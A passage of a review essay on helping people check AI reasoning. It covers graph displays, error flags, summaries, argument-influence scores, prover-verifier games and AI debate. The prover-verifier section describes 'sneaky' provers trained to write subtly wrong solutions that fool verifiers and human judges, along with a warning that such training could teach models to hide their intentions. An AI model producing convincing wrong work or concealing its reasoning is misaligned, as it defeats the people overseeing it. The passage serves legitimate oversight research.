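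ReTrace does not use the kind of graph that worked in Zhou's experiment. Felder and colleagues tried a diagram of boxes and connecting lines in a pilot with four experts, but dropped it because the lines crossed in dense traces and readers had to search for the next step. A reader can follow every line in a graph of seven steps, but deciphering the lines in a graph of a hundred adds to the extraneous load that the graph should reduce.

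### What automatic error flags add and risk

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) kept the connecting lines and added automatic warnings. Their tool, ReasonDiag, handles traces of dozens to over a hundred steps. It splits a trace into sentences, sets aside those with no checkable claim and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each remaining one relies on. It then searches the web to check for factual errors. To check the logic, it translates each inference into formal notation and runs a program that tests whether the conclusion follows.

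Steps that fail a check appear in red. A red outline marks a step that looks sound but depends on a faulty one. In one case, a mathematics student was checking a trace of 97 steps. She selected the final answer and followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed one from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. In plain text, she might have had to reread most of the calculation to find that error.

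ReasonDiag's warnings miss some errors and raise many false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested them on 13 traces in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, ReasonDiag flagged 80% of the sentences that contained errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong caught fewer errors (66%), but 43% of its flags were correct.

Suppose a trace has 100 checkable steps, of which 10 are wrong. At ReasonDiag's average rates, the reviewer would see about 26 flags, 8 on real errors and 18 on correct steps. Checking only the flagged steps would save about three-quarters of the reading, but the reviewer would have to recognise that those 18 steps are correct, and would never look at the other two errors.

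The high rate of false alarms is partly due to the design. ReasonDiag flags a claim when its web search finds conflicting evidence or none at all, and flags an inference that rests on an unstated assumption. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because they think a missed error is worse for the reader than an unnecessary check.

About 44% of the false alarms occurred because the program had wrongly flagged an earlier step and then flagged the steps that relied on it. One trace included the correct claim that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is the difference between two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). The program found a similar but different claim through a web search and treated it as a contradiction, which led to 18 flags in a row. The same trace had another run of 98 flags. In the heat-pump example, a false alarm about the price of electricity would also cast doubt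 on the heating bill and the final recommendation.

A reviewer who traces such a run back to its source can dismiss all the flags at once, but only if they can read the lines. This became difficult when one step influenced many others. One user said that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Users also found it easier to locate a suspicious step than to explain what was wrong with it, especially when the problem was logical.

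Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. No group worked from plain text, and the researchers did not report how many errors the users found or how many false alarms they believed, so it is unclear whether the flags would make reviewers more accurate. Reviewers might also assume that unmarked steps are safe.

Many users never see a full trace. As of March 2026, the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary of the model's reasoning. ReasonDiag can work from a summary that has enough steps, but it can't flag mistakes in parts the summary leaves out.

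### Why people like some formats that don't help them

In the experiments by Zhou and Wang, graphs helped people find mistakes in arithmetic and verbal reasoning. In both kinds of problem, a line in the graph can show which earlier results a step depends on. The reader doesn't have to remember those results or search for them, and can concentrate on whether the step follows.

The two studies disagree on how people felt about the graphs. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, students rated the graph highest for understanding, help in spotting errors and overall satisfaction, and plain text lowest. This may be partly because Zhou's plain text had no visual aids, while Wang's text already had headings and bullet points, which left less for the graph to improve on. The graphs also differed. Zhou's revealed a short calculation one step at a time, but Wang's had to show objections and rejected options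 as well, which produced the branching that people complained about.

The participants' aims could also matter. Zhou's students had to judge whether solutions were right, and nearly all were wrong, so a format that exposed errors made the task easier. Wang's participants were trying to answer puzzles with help from an AI and could earn a bonus for correct answers, so for them an exposed error meant the help had failed. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

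A third experiment found another mismatch between ratings and results. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model write its reasoning as self-contained steps, each stating its goal, premises and result. Readers could click on a step to highlight the ones it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could correct it and have the model redo the rest. Eighty people used either this format or standard text to check four arithmetic solutions, two of which were right and two of which contained mistakes the model had made itself.

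People rated the new format as significantly easier to use and more useful, but there is no sign that it made them better at checking. Those who used it judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for those who read standard text. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognised at least one of the two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 with standard text. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the model generated separate solutions for each format, so the errors may not have been equally hard to find.

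Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits. Self-contained steps have to repeat their context, and the new format was about three times as long as standard text. Barkallah and colleagues' method for checking mathematical proofs also restates the premises of each step, and it helped a language model find errors. But a person may lose more from reading three times as much text than they gain from having the premises restated.

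A company that chose between formats by asking users would have chosen wrongly both times, picking graphs for Wang's visual puzzles and text for the verbal problems.

### No measured maximum

Neither main experiment shows how large a graph a person can check. Zhou and colleagues kept solutions to between four and seven steps because errors in shorter ones might be too obvious and longer ones might overburden people, so their experiment could not find the length at which people become overloaded. Students took about 58 seconds per solution with the graph, or roughly 10 seconds per step. At that pace, a trace of 100 steps would take nearly 18 minutes, and it is unknown whether people would still find 85% of the faulty steps.

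Wang's experiment did not compare small and large graphs of the same problem, although harder problems could produce larger graphs. The researchers instructed the model to use as few boxes as it could without losing any of the reasoning. Based on complaints about branching, they propose that adding boxes improves judgement up to a point and then worsens it. They didn't test this, and the complaints are weak evidence for it, because the same people judged the verbal problems better with graphs than with text.

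The only specific limit comes from Graphionale's design stage, where one person preferred three to four layers and at most 20 boxes. People worked with much longer traces in *ReTrace* and *When the Chain Breaks*, but they had summaries, filters or warnings to help them, and nobody varied the length to see when accuracy fell.

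## Short, full or staged explanations: an experiment on training-data explanations

Designers have no measured limit on how much reasoning people can check, so they have to guess, and a cautious designer will show less. A tool can summarize the reasoning, keep the detail behind a click (progressive disclosure), or show a few arguments in full and drop the others.

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested summaries and progressive disclosure with 32 people. The explanations described the data an AI system had learned from rather than its reasons for a particular answer. For example, someone using a property recommender might want to know which cities its sales records cover.

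### The same content at two lengths

Anik and Bunt wrote a short and a detailed explanation with the same core content. They presented each with and without progressive disclosure, making four versions. Participants used the explanations to assess AI systems, filled in questionnaires and gave interviews. They also listed the systems' advantages and disadvantages, and the researchers judged how accurate these critiques were.

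With the detailed explanations, participants rated the systems as fairer and more trustworthy, and felt they understood and learned more. They also reported significantly higher cognitive load, but still preferred the detail. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce the load. It made people feel they had learned more, but had no meaningful effect on their trust or on how well they thought they understood.

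Progressive disclosure may have had little overload to relieve. A companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), reports an average load of 3.5 on a seven-point scale for detailed explanations, which is below the midpoint. Progressive disclosure might help more with an argument tree of 73 boxes.

Most of these results describe how people felt. The critiques were meant to test understanding, but Anik and Bunt consider them a limited measure because participants drew different and equally defensible conclusions from the same information. Anik and Bunt also warn that detailed explanations may make people overestimate their understanding, and they saw participants read some parts and overlook others. The experiment had no wrong answers for people to catch, so it can't show whether detail reduces over-trust.

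Anik gives a more favourable account of progressive disclosure on a project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026).

| | The two papers | The project page |
|---|---|---|
| Load of staged detail | Staging did not reliably reduce load | About the same as for a summary |
| Preferred explanation | Detailed | Summary |
| Quality of critiques | Accuracy is a limited measure of understanding | Highest with staged detail; full detail at once not consistently better than a summary |

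The papers deserve more weight than the project page because both researchers signed them, one appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, and the page has no figures to support its claims. Anik also writes on the page that each participant saw only one of the four versions, which would leave about eight people per version. With groups that small, only a very large difference would be convincing. Staged detail may still combine the benefits of full detail with the ease of a summary, but this experiment is not good evidence that it does.

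### How often people open hidden detail

Progressive disclosure dates from the Xerox Star, an office computer of the early 1980s, and early word processors. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposed using it for AI explanations, partly because people in conversation explain themselves only when the situation calls for it. Letting readers decide when to ask for more assumes that they can tell when they need it. In the heat-pump example, a householder who sees only "the heating bill will fall" has no hint that the price of electricity, one click away, is a problem.

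People open some kinds of hidden detail much more than others. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that explains security warnings to programmers, showing the essentials first and more on request. Of 16 participants, only 6 opened the optional "deep dive", 12 times in total, but 12 opened explanations of individual steps, 134 times in total. Readers probably have more reason to open an explanation of a step that puzzles them than a longer version of everything.

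Johnson and colleagues compared this tool with its predecessor in an experiment with 24 people. They found that the odds of proposing a correct fix were 2.6 times higher with the new tool, but detected no difference in how well people judged whether a warning was real, which is closer to a reviewer's task. The new tool also differed in other ways, such as searching the programmer's own code before explaining a warning, so the improvement can't be credited to staging alone.

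People open few of the sources behind AI answers. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), most participants never clicked through to an original source. They averaged 0.85 clicks when they had to expand a list to see the sources, and 0.32 when they could preview a source by pointing at it. The preview may have told people enough, so fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), an experiment with 372 people, the AI showed participants with collapsible sources about 26 citations, and they clicked on citations 4.03 times on average. Even if every click opened a different citation, they opened only about 15% of them.

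Data from everyday use may eventually give a better picture. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released records from Asta, a research assistant that can collapse each section of a report to a one-sentence summary. The records cover 258,935 queries and 432,059 actions, about 1.7 per query. The actions include opening sections, checking evidence, following links and giving feedback, and the totals combine Asta's report writer with a separate tool for finding papers. Experienced users engaged more with the supporting citations, so habits formed in a short experiment may not last.

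Showing people a full explanation doesn't ensure that they read it either. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the vast majority of participants did not read every explanation in detail. Many missed an attention test hidden in explanations for an easy question, where the AI agreed with the answer they had already chosen. The researchers wonder whether people read closely only when the AI disagrees with them. If so, neither staged nor full explanations would help much when a reviewer has made the same mistake as the AI.

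### What a summary can leave out

A more basic weakness of summaries is that they may omit the faulty step. Readers can't inspect a missing step the way they can open a collapsed section, and they may not notice that it's missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on reasoning with planted errors and found that they seldom detected omissions. This may be because people are used to filling in unstated premises.

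Shortening can also make a text harder to interpret. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked readers' eyes as they read news articles with notices about the use of AI. Detailed notices made little difference compared with no notice. One-line notices affected how people read, and in interviews participants found them ambiguous because they didn't specify which steps had involved AI. Neither readers' ratings of their cognitive load nor their pupil size revealed this effect. Ratings like those in Anik and Bunt's experiment could therefore miss some of the difficulty that a summary causes.

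The best evidence on length and error detection comes from Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an answer and analysis from GPT-5, and asked whether the AI was correct. Eight answers were correct and seven had planted errors. The texts ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The table gives the rates they estimated with a statistical model and the d′ calculated from those rates. A d′ of 0 means that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

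| Length of the AI's text | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% | 21% | 0.3 |

People who read short texts were no more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one. Medium texts did best on both measures, but people who read them still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

Medium texts may have done better only because of the questions they were paired with. Each question came with a text of only one length, and the seven wrong answers were split among three lengths, so each length had only two or three. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of rejecting wrong answers also overlap (36% to 71% for medium texts, 17% to 49% for long ones). A better test would show the same faulty argument at several lengths.

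The planted errors were also unusual, because Friedman and colleagues changed only the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact. An attentive reader could therefore notice that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning, and one participant remarked that "there is a switch at the end". If a summary leaves out a faulty step, the reader has no such contradiction to notice.

### Choosing arguments by their influence

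Selecting arguments avoids rewriting them, but the tool needs a way to decide which ones matter. ArgLLM-App calculates its answer from scores, so a program can measure how much each argument affects the result. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, describe three ways of doing this:

- Removal influence is the strength of the root minus its strength when the argument is deleted.
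- Gradient influence is how quickly the root's strength changes as the argument's base score changes, per unit of base score.
- Shapley influence is the average change in the root when the argument is added to some of the others, taken over every possible order of adding them.

In the heat-pump tree, the root has a strength of 0.74. Deleting the argument about the grant raises the objection about cost from 0.36 to 0.72, and the root falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.72) = 0.56. The grant's removal influence is therefore 0.74 − 0.56 = 0.18. Here are all the scores for that tree:

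| Argument | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heating bill will fall | +0.42 | +0.40 | +0.39 |
| Three units of heat per unit of electricity | +0.18 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Electricity costs four times as much as gas | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| The household will not earn back the cost | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| A sale in five years | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| A public grant | +0.18 | +0.30 | +0.10 |

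The Shapley scores add up to 0.24, exactly how far the arguments move the root from its neutral starting point of 0.5. The three measures rank some arguments differently. The planned sale ranks fifth by removal but joint second by gradient, so the choice of measure affects what the reader sees.

If the tool hides the two arguments with the least influence, it will hide the price of electricity, whichever of the three measures it uses. But at that price the bill will rise, so the tool will have hidden the fact that undermines its main argument. The price has little influence because the program gave it a low base score of 0.4. With a base score of 1, its removal influence would have been −0.22, and the tool would have kept it. Influence scores measure how much each argument moved the program's answer, so if the program underrates an argument, its influence score will understate its importance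 too.

A tool can instead show a small change that would reverse the answer, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for changes to the base scores that would produce a desired result. The search often succeeds on the layered graphs common in applications, but it can't always determine whether such a change exists.

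For the heat pump, the tool could show that cutting the heating-bill score from 0.8 to 0.2 would by itself reverse the answer. That points the reviewer to the right branch, but the explanation leaves out the price of electricity, which would justify so large a cut.

There can also be several ways to reverse an answer. Raising the price argument to 1 and lowering the grant to 0.5 would bring the root down to exactly 0.5, which the program does not count as a yes. A tool that measured changes only by the number of scores altered would never show this change, because it alters two. A reviewer might find it more useful than the other change, since it involves facts that can be looked up.

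Yin and colleagues mainly propose selecting arguments according to the comparison the reader has in mind. In their example, a program classifies an animal as a zebra because it has stripes and eats plants. A reader who asks why it isn't a horse needs to know about the stripes, since horses also eat plants, while a reader who asks why it isn't a tiger needs to know about the diet. They calculate each argument's influence on both options and subtract one from the other, so arguments that help both equally cancel out. If these influence scores are right, this shortens the explanation without removing anything that separates the two options. It can still mislead someone who wants to know whether either option is any good. For example, if two heating systems both depend on cheap electricity, the comparison would leave out that shared weakness.

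### The explanations people choose for themselves

Another way to decide what to keep is to study which arguments people pick. Scheffers (2023) asked 127 people to explain conclusions in a series of scenarios for a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*. They preferred small explanations made of direct defenders, which are arguments that attack an objection to the conclusion. In the heat-pump tree, the grant is a direct defender because it attacks the objection about cost.

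The thesis builds on a branch of logic that studies which arguments survive attack. For example, *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) asks which arguments are necessary or sufficient for accepting a conclusion. If the heat-pump tree had only attacks, the grant would be both necessary and sufficient, since it defeats the only direct objection and nothing attacks it. The explanation would be "replace the boiler, because a grant covers most of the cost". That is short and easy to remember, but it leaves out the heating bill.

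A later paper from Utrecht, *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study* (2024), had participants select arguments from a graph to explain another argument in it. Their choices fitted the theory's idea that the arguments in an explanation should be linked by attacks. Both studies examined how people explain things, and neither tested whether the chosen arguments help anyone catch a mistake. Scheffers also cautions that the task's difficulty may have affected the results. People who find a task hard may pick fewer arguments just to finish it.

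In *Explainable agency* (2024), by contrast, people preferred more complex explanations up to a point, though the most complex one was unpopular. They may have wanted more because they had to judge whether evidence supported a prediction. Someone judging an explanation needs enough detail to test it, including details that the person giving it might leave out as obvious. Anik and Bunt's participants also had to assess something, and they too preferred detail.

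As with the graphs for visual puzzles, people don't always check best with the format they prefer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several ways of writing out a model's reasoning. The most popular was Plan-and-Solve, in which the model sets out a plan and then follows it, but it had one of the highest false alarm rates. Participants thought Least-to-Most, which works up from simpler sub-problems, was the best for evaluating reasoning critically and locating errors. But the formats they rated best for checking had the highest false alarm rates. Ordinary step-by-step text, the least structured format, gave the best results overall. Participants' opinions weren't always misleading, since they rated this format the easiest to interpret.

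*PaperTrail* (2026) found the opposite mismatch when it tested an interface that links the claims in an AI's answer to evidence in research papers. People scrutinised claims more critically with this interface but rated it significantly less usable than the ordinary version. They may have needed more time to get used to it, or they may have disliked the extra work of checking.

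## Prover-verifier games: training models to write solutions people can check

Summaries, collapsible sections and the graphs that Zhou and colleagues tested all rearrange an explanation that a model has already written, even if it is muddled. Developers can also change what the model writes. In a prover-verifier game, a large model learns to write solutions that a smaller model can judge correctly, in the hope that people will find them easier to judge too.

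### Text that helps a model may not help a reader

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. The reasoning trace only has to help the model reach the correct answer, so this reward doesn't encourage the model to make the trace readable.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared how useful reasoning traces are for training models with how clear people find them. Each question came with a short list of facts about a person and asked about events that overlapped in time. The researchers trained four small models on each of four kinds of trace: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on R1's raw traces. The researchers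 also asked 25 people per kind of trace to read five examples and rate them from 1 to 5.

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning is consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

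People found R1's traces the hardest to follow, though their clarity ratings were still above the midpoint of 3. The program's traces were the easiest to follow but helped the models least. Bhambri and colleagues label the reported ratings medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings would be a whole number, so they are probably averages. The participants only gave opinions and were not asked to find mistakes. How people rate a format can differ from how well they find mistakes in it.

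In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models and found that R1 and two others often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were more legible. Accuracy fell heavily when a model received only the legible parts of its trace, which suggests that the illegible text helped the models reach their answers. But among many answers to the same question, Jose found no real link between illegibility and accuracy.

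The finding about R1 may also depend on which company runs the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a repeat of the test with a different provider gave an average illegibility score of 2.30 instead of 4.30.

### How the game works

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version of the game, developed at OpenAI using models from the GPT-4 family. The researchers first trained a model on grade-school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less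 optimised ones.

In the game, a large model called the prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model called the verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Depending on its instructions, the prover plays either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. In both roles it earns rewards for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one.

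Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They train the prover in both roles against that verifier.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

An incorrect solution that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example for it in the next, so the sneaky prover has to make subtler mistakes. The helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier will still accept as it gets harder to fool.

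In theory, the game should end with a verifier that accepts every solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution that a similar prover could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. But the proof assumes a prover that can produce any solution, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

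The details of the reward matter. Let V be the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. In the version that worked best, the prover's reward is

V, if V is positive and the solution fits the prover's role;

−V, if V is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role;

−1, if V is zero or negative.

A helpful prover that writes a correct but unconvincing solution therefore gets −1, while a wrong solution with a V of 0.5 loses it only 0.5. This puts strong pressure on the prover to be convincing and may be one reason it lost accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

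### What people could check

In the main human study, 75 paid contractors made 15,983 judgements of whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. Over successive rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, they judged its solutions only about as well as they had judged the original model's, but the prover now solved many more problems.

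People got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. Early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single flaw, such as an equation that misstates the problem. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, with a minute per solution. Fatigue might explain the decline, but practice can't, because it should have made them better at the later rounds.

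The helpful and sneaky provers are one model with different instructions, so a company that deployed the helpful prover would be deploying a model that had also practised writing convincing wrong solutions. A prover can be trained without a sneaky role by rewarding it just for high scores from the verifier, but the same pilot found no significant improvement in people's accuracy from this method.

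According to OpenAI, the game also raised accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that 60% of problems were solved after the game and 80% after training for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax. They thought it might shrink if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution to make it readable.

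### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kim and Lee tried this. They train a solver for correctness and then leave it alone. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check. The translator also has two roles: a faithful one, which must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky one, which must argue for a wrong answer. Its objective, averaged over problems, is

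½ r(v, f) + ½ r(v′, w).

For the faithful rewrite, v is the verifier's score, and f is 1 if the rewrite keeps the solver's answer and 0 if it doesn't. For the sneaky rewrite, v′ is the verifier's score, and w is 1 if the answer is wrong. The reward r is always higher when the translator fits its role, and then rises with the verifier's score. The verifier's objective is to tell right answers from wrong ones.

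Kim and Lee used small, old models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They trained the models on 16,000 grade-school problems over eight rounds and tested them on 1,024 more.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

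The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. This test is less demanding than it appears, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it. The 22.3% figure probably also overstates how much accuracy is lost in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee changed several details of that game and stopped it after four rounds. They also point out that its prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of the low score.

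It is less clear whether the rewrites are easier to check, because Kim and Lee tested them only with models, not people. They found that the rewrites generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but in one example the final rewrite omits a step needed to check the answer. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver correctly calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. The final rewrite gives the 42 and the 126, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. A reader has to supply the missing addition to see which answer is right.

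The problem is bigger when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. The faithful translator must keep the wrong answer, and the objective rewards it for making that answer convincing. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both roles try to trick the verifier in these cases. This does no harm if the verifier is perfect, but human reviewers make mistakes.

The reward used in practice only partly corrects this. When an answer is wrong, a version that the verifier scores as more convincing than average gets a penalty that grows with its score. A less convincing version gets a flat penalty of 2, which is always larger, because with four versions per problem the growing penalty can't exceed about 1.7. The translator therefore still gets a smaller penalty if it makes a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average.

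### Whether the rewrite reports the real reasoning

Kim and Lee call a rewrite faithful if it has the same final answer as the original. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a stricter standard for reasoning traces. The trace must contain enough information to reach the answer and capture everything in the question that affected the answer, and the model must use the trace to produce the answer. A translator's text can't meet the last condition, because the solver chooses the answer before the translator starts writing.

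For a maths problem, it may not matter how the solver found the answer, because the answer is right if every step of the rewritten solution is sound. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction between legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, and explanations of how the model reasoned.

A mismatch between the solver's reasons and the translator's argument matters more for advice that no short proof can settle, such as whether to buy a heat pump, where the answer depends on weighing considerations. Suppose the solver recommended the heat pump because of an advertisement on a web page it had read, and the translator then wrote a tidy argument about efficiency that left out the price of electricity. The householder could check every statement in that argument without learning about the advertisement, and so would have less reason to look for the missing price.

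Separating solving from rewriting does help anyone who wants to monitor the solver. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's own reasoning to look good could teach the model to hide its intentions. With a separate translator, the solver's trace isn't trained to look good, and an investigator who can read it can compare it with the rewrite.

### A small model as a stand-in for a person

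Using a small model as the verifier makes sense only if checking is easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) gives some evidence that it is. Three models wrote solutions to difficult maths problems and then checked their own steps. Each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The two shares would have been equal if a model had approved every step, so each model must have caught some of its mistakes.

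The same things must also be easy for the verifier and for people. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well legibility carried over from their verifier to their contractors, but the verifier's size mattered. A verifier with a tenth of the usual compute led to unstable training and degenerate solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. People can't be placed on a scale of model size, so developers would have to test the solutions on the intended readers to know whether the verifier was suitable.

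An explanation can also help a model much more than it helps a person. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students who had passed a placement test to judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the justifications helped. Three language models that had to judge without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justification. Some of this gain arose because the researchers chose problems that such models would judge wrongly about half the time without a justification. The students could apparently work out enough for themselves that the justification added little.

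Zhu and colleagues then used models as judges in a larger set of tests. The judges caught more errors when the justifications included added information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, but not when the justifications were only rewritten in a different style. Similarly, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting evidence in more fluent prose barely helped one model predict another's answers. A translator trained against a verifier might do better than these rewrites, but it too can use only the solver's material. Zhu and colleagues also found that stronger models' wrong answers tended to be harder for the judges to catch, so the need for legible solutions may grow as models improve.

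Another measure of how easily small models can follow a reasoning trace might rank reasoning models differently than people would. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models increasingly long opening parts of correct traces and averaged how often they reached the right answer. Of the 12 reasoning models compared, the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third, although people in Bhambri's study rated its traces the hardest to follow.

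The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different tasks and Bhambri and colleagues compared R1's traces with cleaned-up versions, not with other models' traces. Together they show that a trace can be good material for a small model and still be tiring to read. Roytburg and colleagues did not test legibility for people, which they say may differ.

Their measure predicted how well weak models could check solutions to maths problems. It didn't predict this for graduate-level science questions once they controlled for length, probably because the weak models lacked the necessary facts. Human reviewers outside their own field have a similar problem, and clearer writing won't fully make up for what they don't know.

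A model's verdict may also depend little on the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examined models that stand in for human readers and found that on easy tasks, explanations changed their predictions little, apparently because the models could rely on their existing knowledge. Similarly, a verifier that can solve a school maths problem by itself might approve a solution without following its reasoning, and training would then give the prover no incentive to write clearly.

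### Solutions that are too long to read

Legibility training can make each step clearer, but a reader still has to get through all of them. In Roytburg's comparison, traces averaged 686 tokens (words or parts of words) for Gemma-3-12B and 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B. If four tokens make three words and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading a trace of average length without checking it takes about 2 minutes for Gemma-3-12B and about 17 for OpenReasoning-32B, while the contractors in OpenAI's study had 45 seconds.

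The longer traces were also more useful to the weak models, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and usefulness across the comparison. A verifier that can process thousands of tokens in seconds puts no direct pressure on a prover to write short solutions. Kim and Lee's translator did become briefer, but in the library example it did so by leaving out a step that a reader needs.

If a solution is long enough, no improvement in style would make it practical for a person to check. Zhou's students needed about 10 seconds per step with a graph. At that rate, a solution of 10,000 steps would take about 28 hours to check, and writing that halved the time per step would still leave 14 hours of work.

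The alternative is to let the reviewer ask for parts of the solution. In the protocol Zhang and colleagues analyse, the reviewer starts from an outline and can question a premise, ask for the support behind an inference or propose a counterexample. Clear writing helps because it makes each check easier, but a clarification alone doesn't count as evidence for the claim, however well written it is.

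The model's replies can also lead the reviewer away from the flaw by influencing what they ask next. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues require that in every round the reviewer has a fixed chance of making a check the model can't influence, such as one picked at random from a list of requirements. But the householder has no list of everything that could be wrong with the case for a heat pump.

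## AI debate: asking the judge to check one disputed branch

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate, a training method in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system has a reason to search the other's argument for mistakes, so the judge may only need to check the part they dispute.

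In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one AI system submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing what it does. The opponent disputes a line of the trace that calls a library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can check which version the program uses without reading the rest of the change.

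### One path through 1,024 leaves

Suppose an AI system defends a claim by splitting it into two subclaims, both of which must be true for the claim to hold. It could split each of those into two more, and so on to a depth of 10. The full tree would have 2,047 claims, 1,024 of them on the bottom row. If the top claim is false and the split is valid, at least one of the two subclaims is false. The opponent picks a false one, the defender splits it, and the opponent picks again. After ten choices, one claim from the bottom row remains, and the judge checks it. If it is false, the opponent wins.

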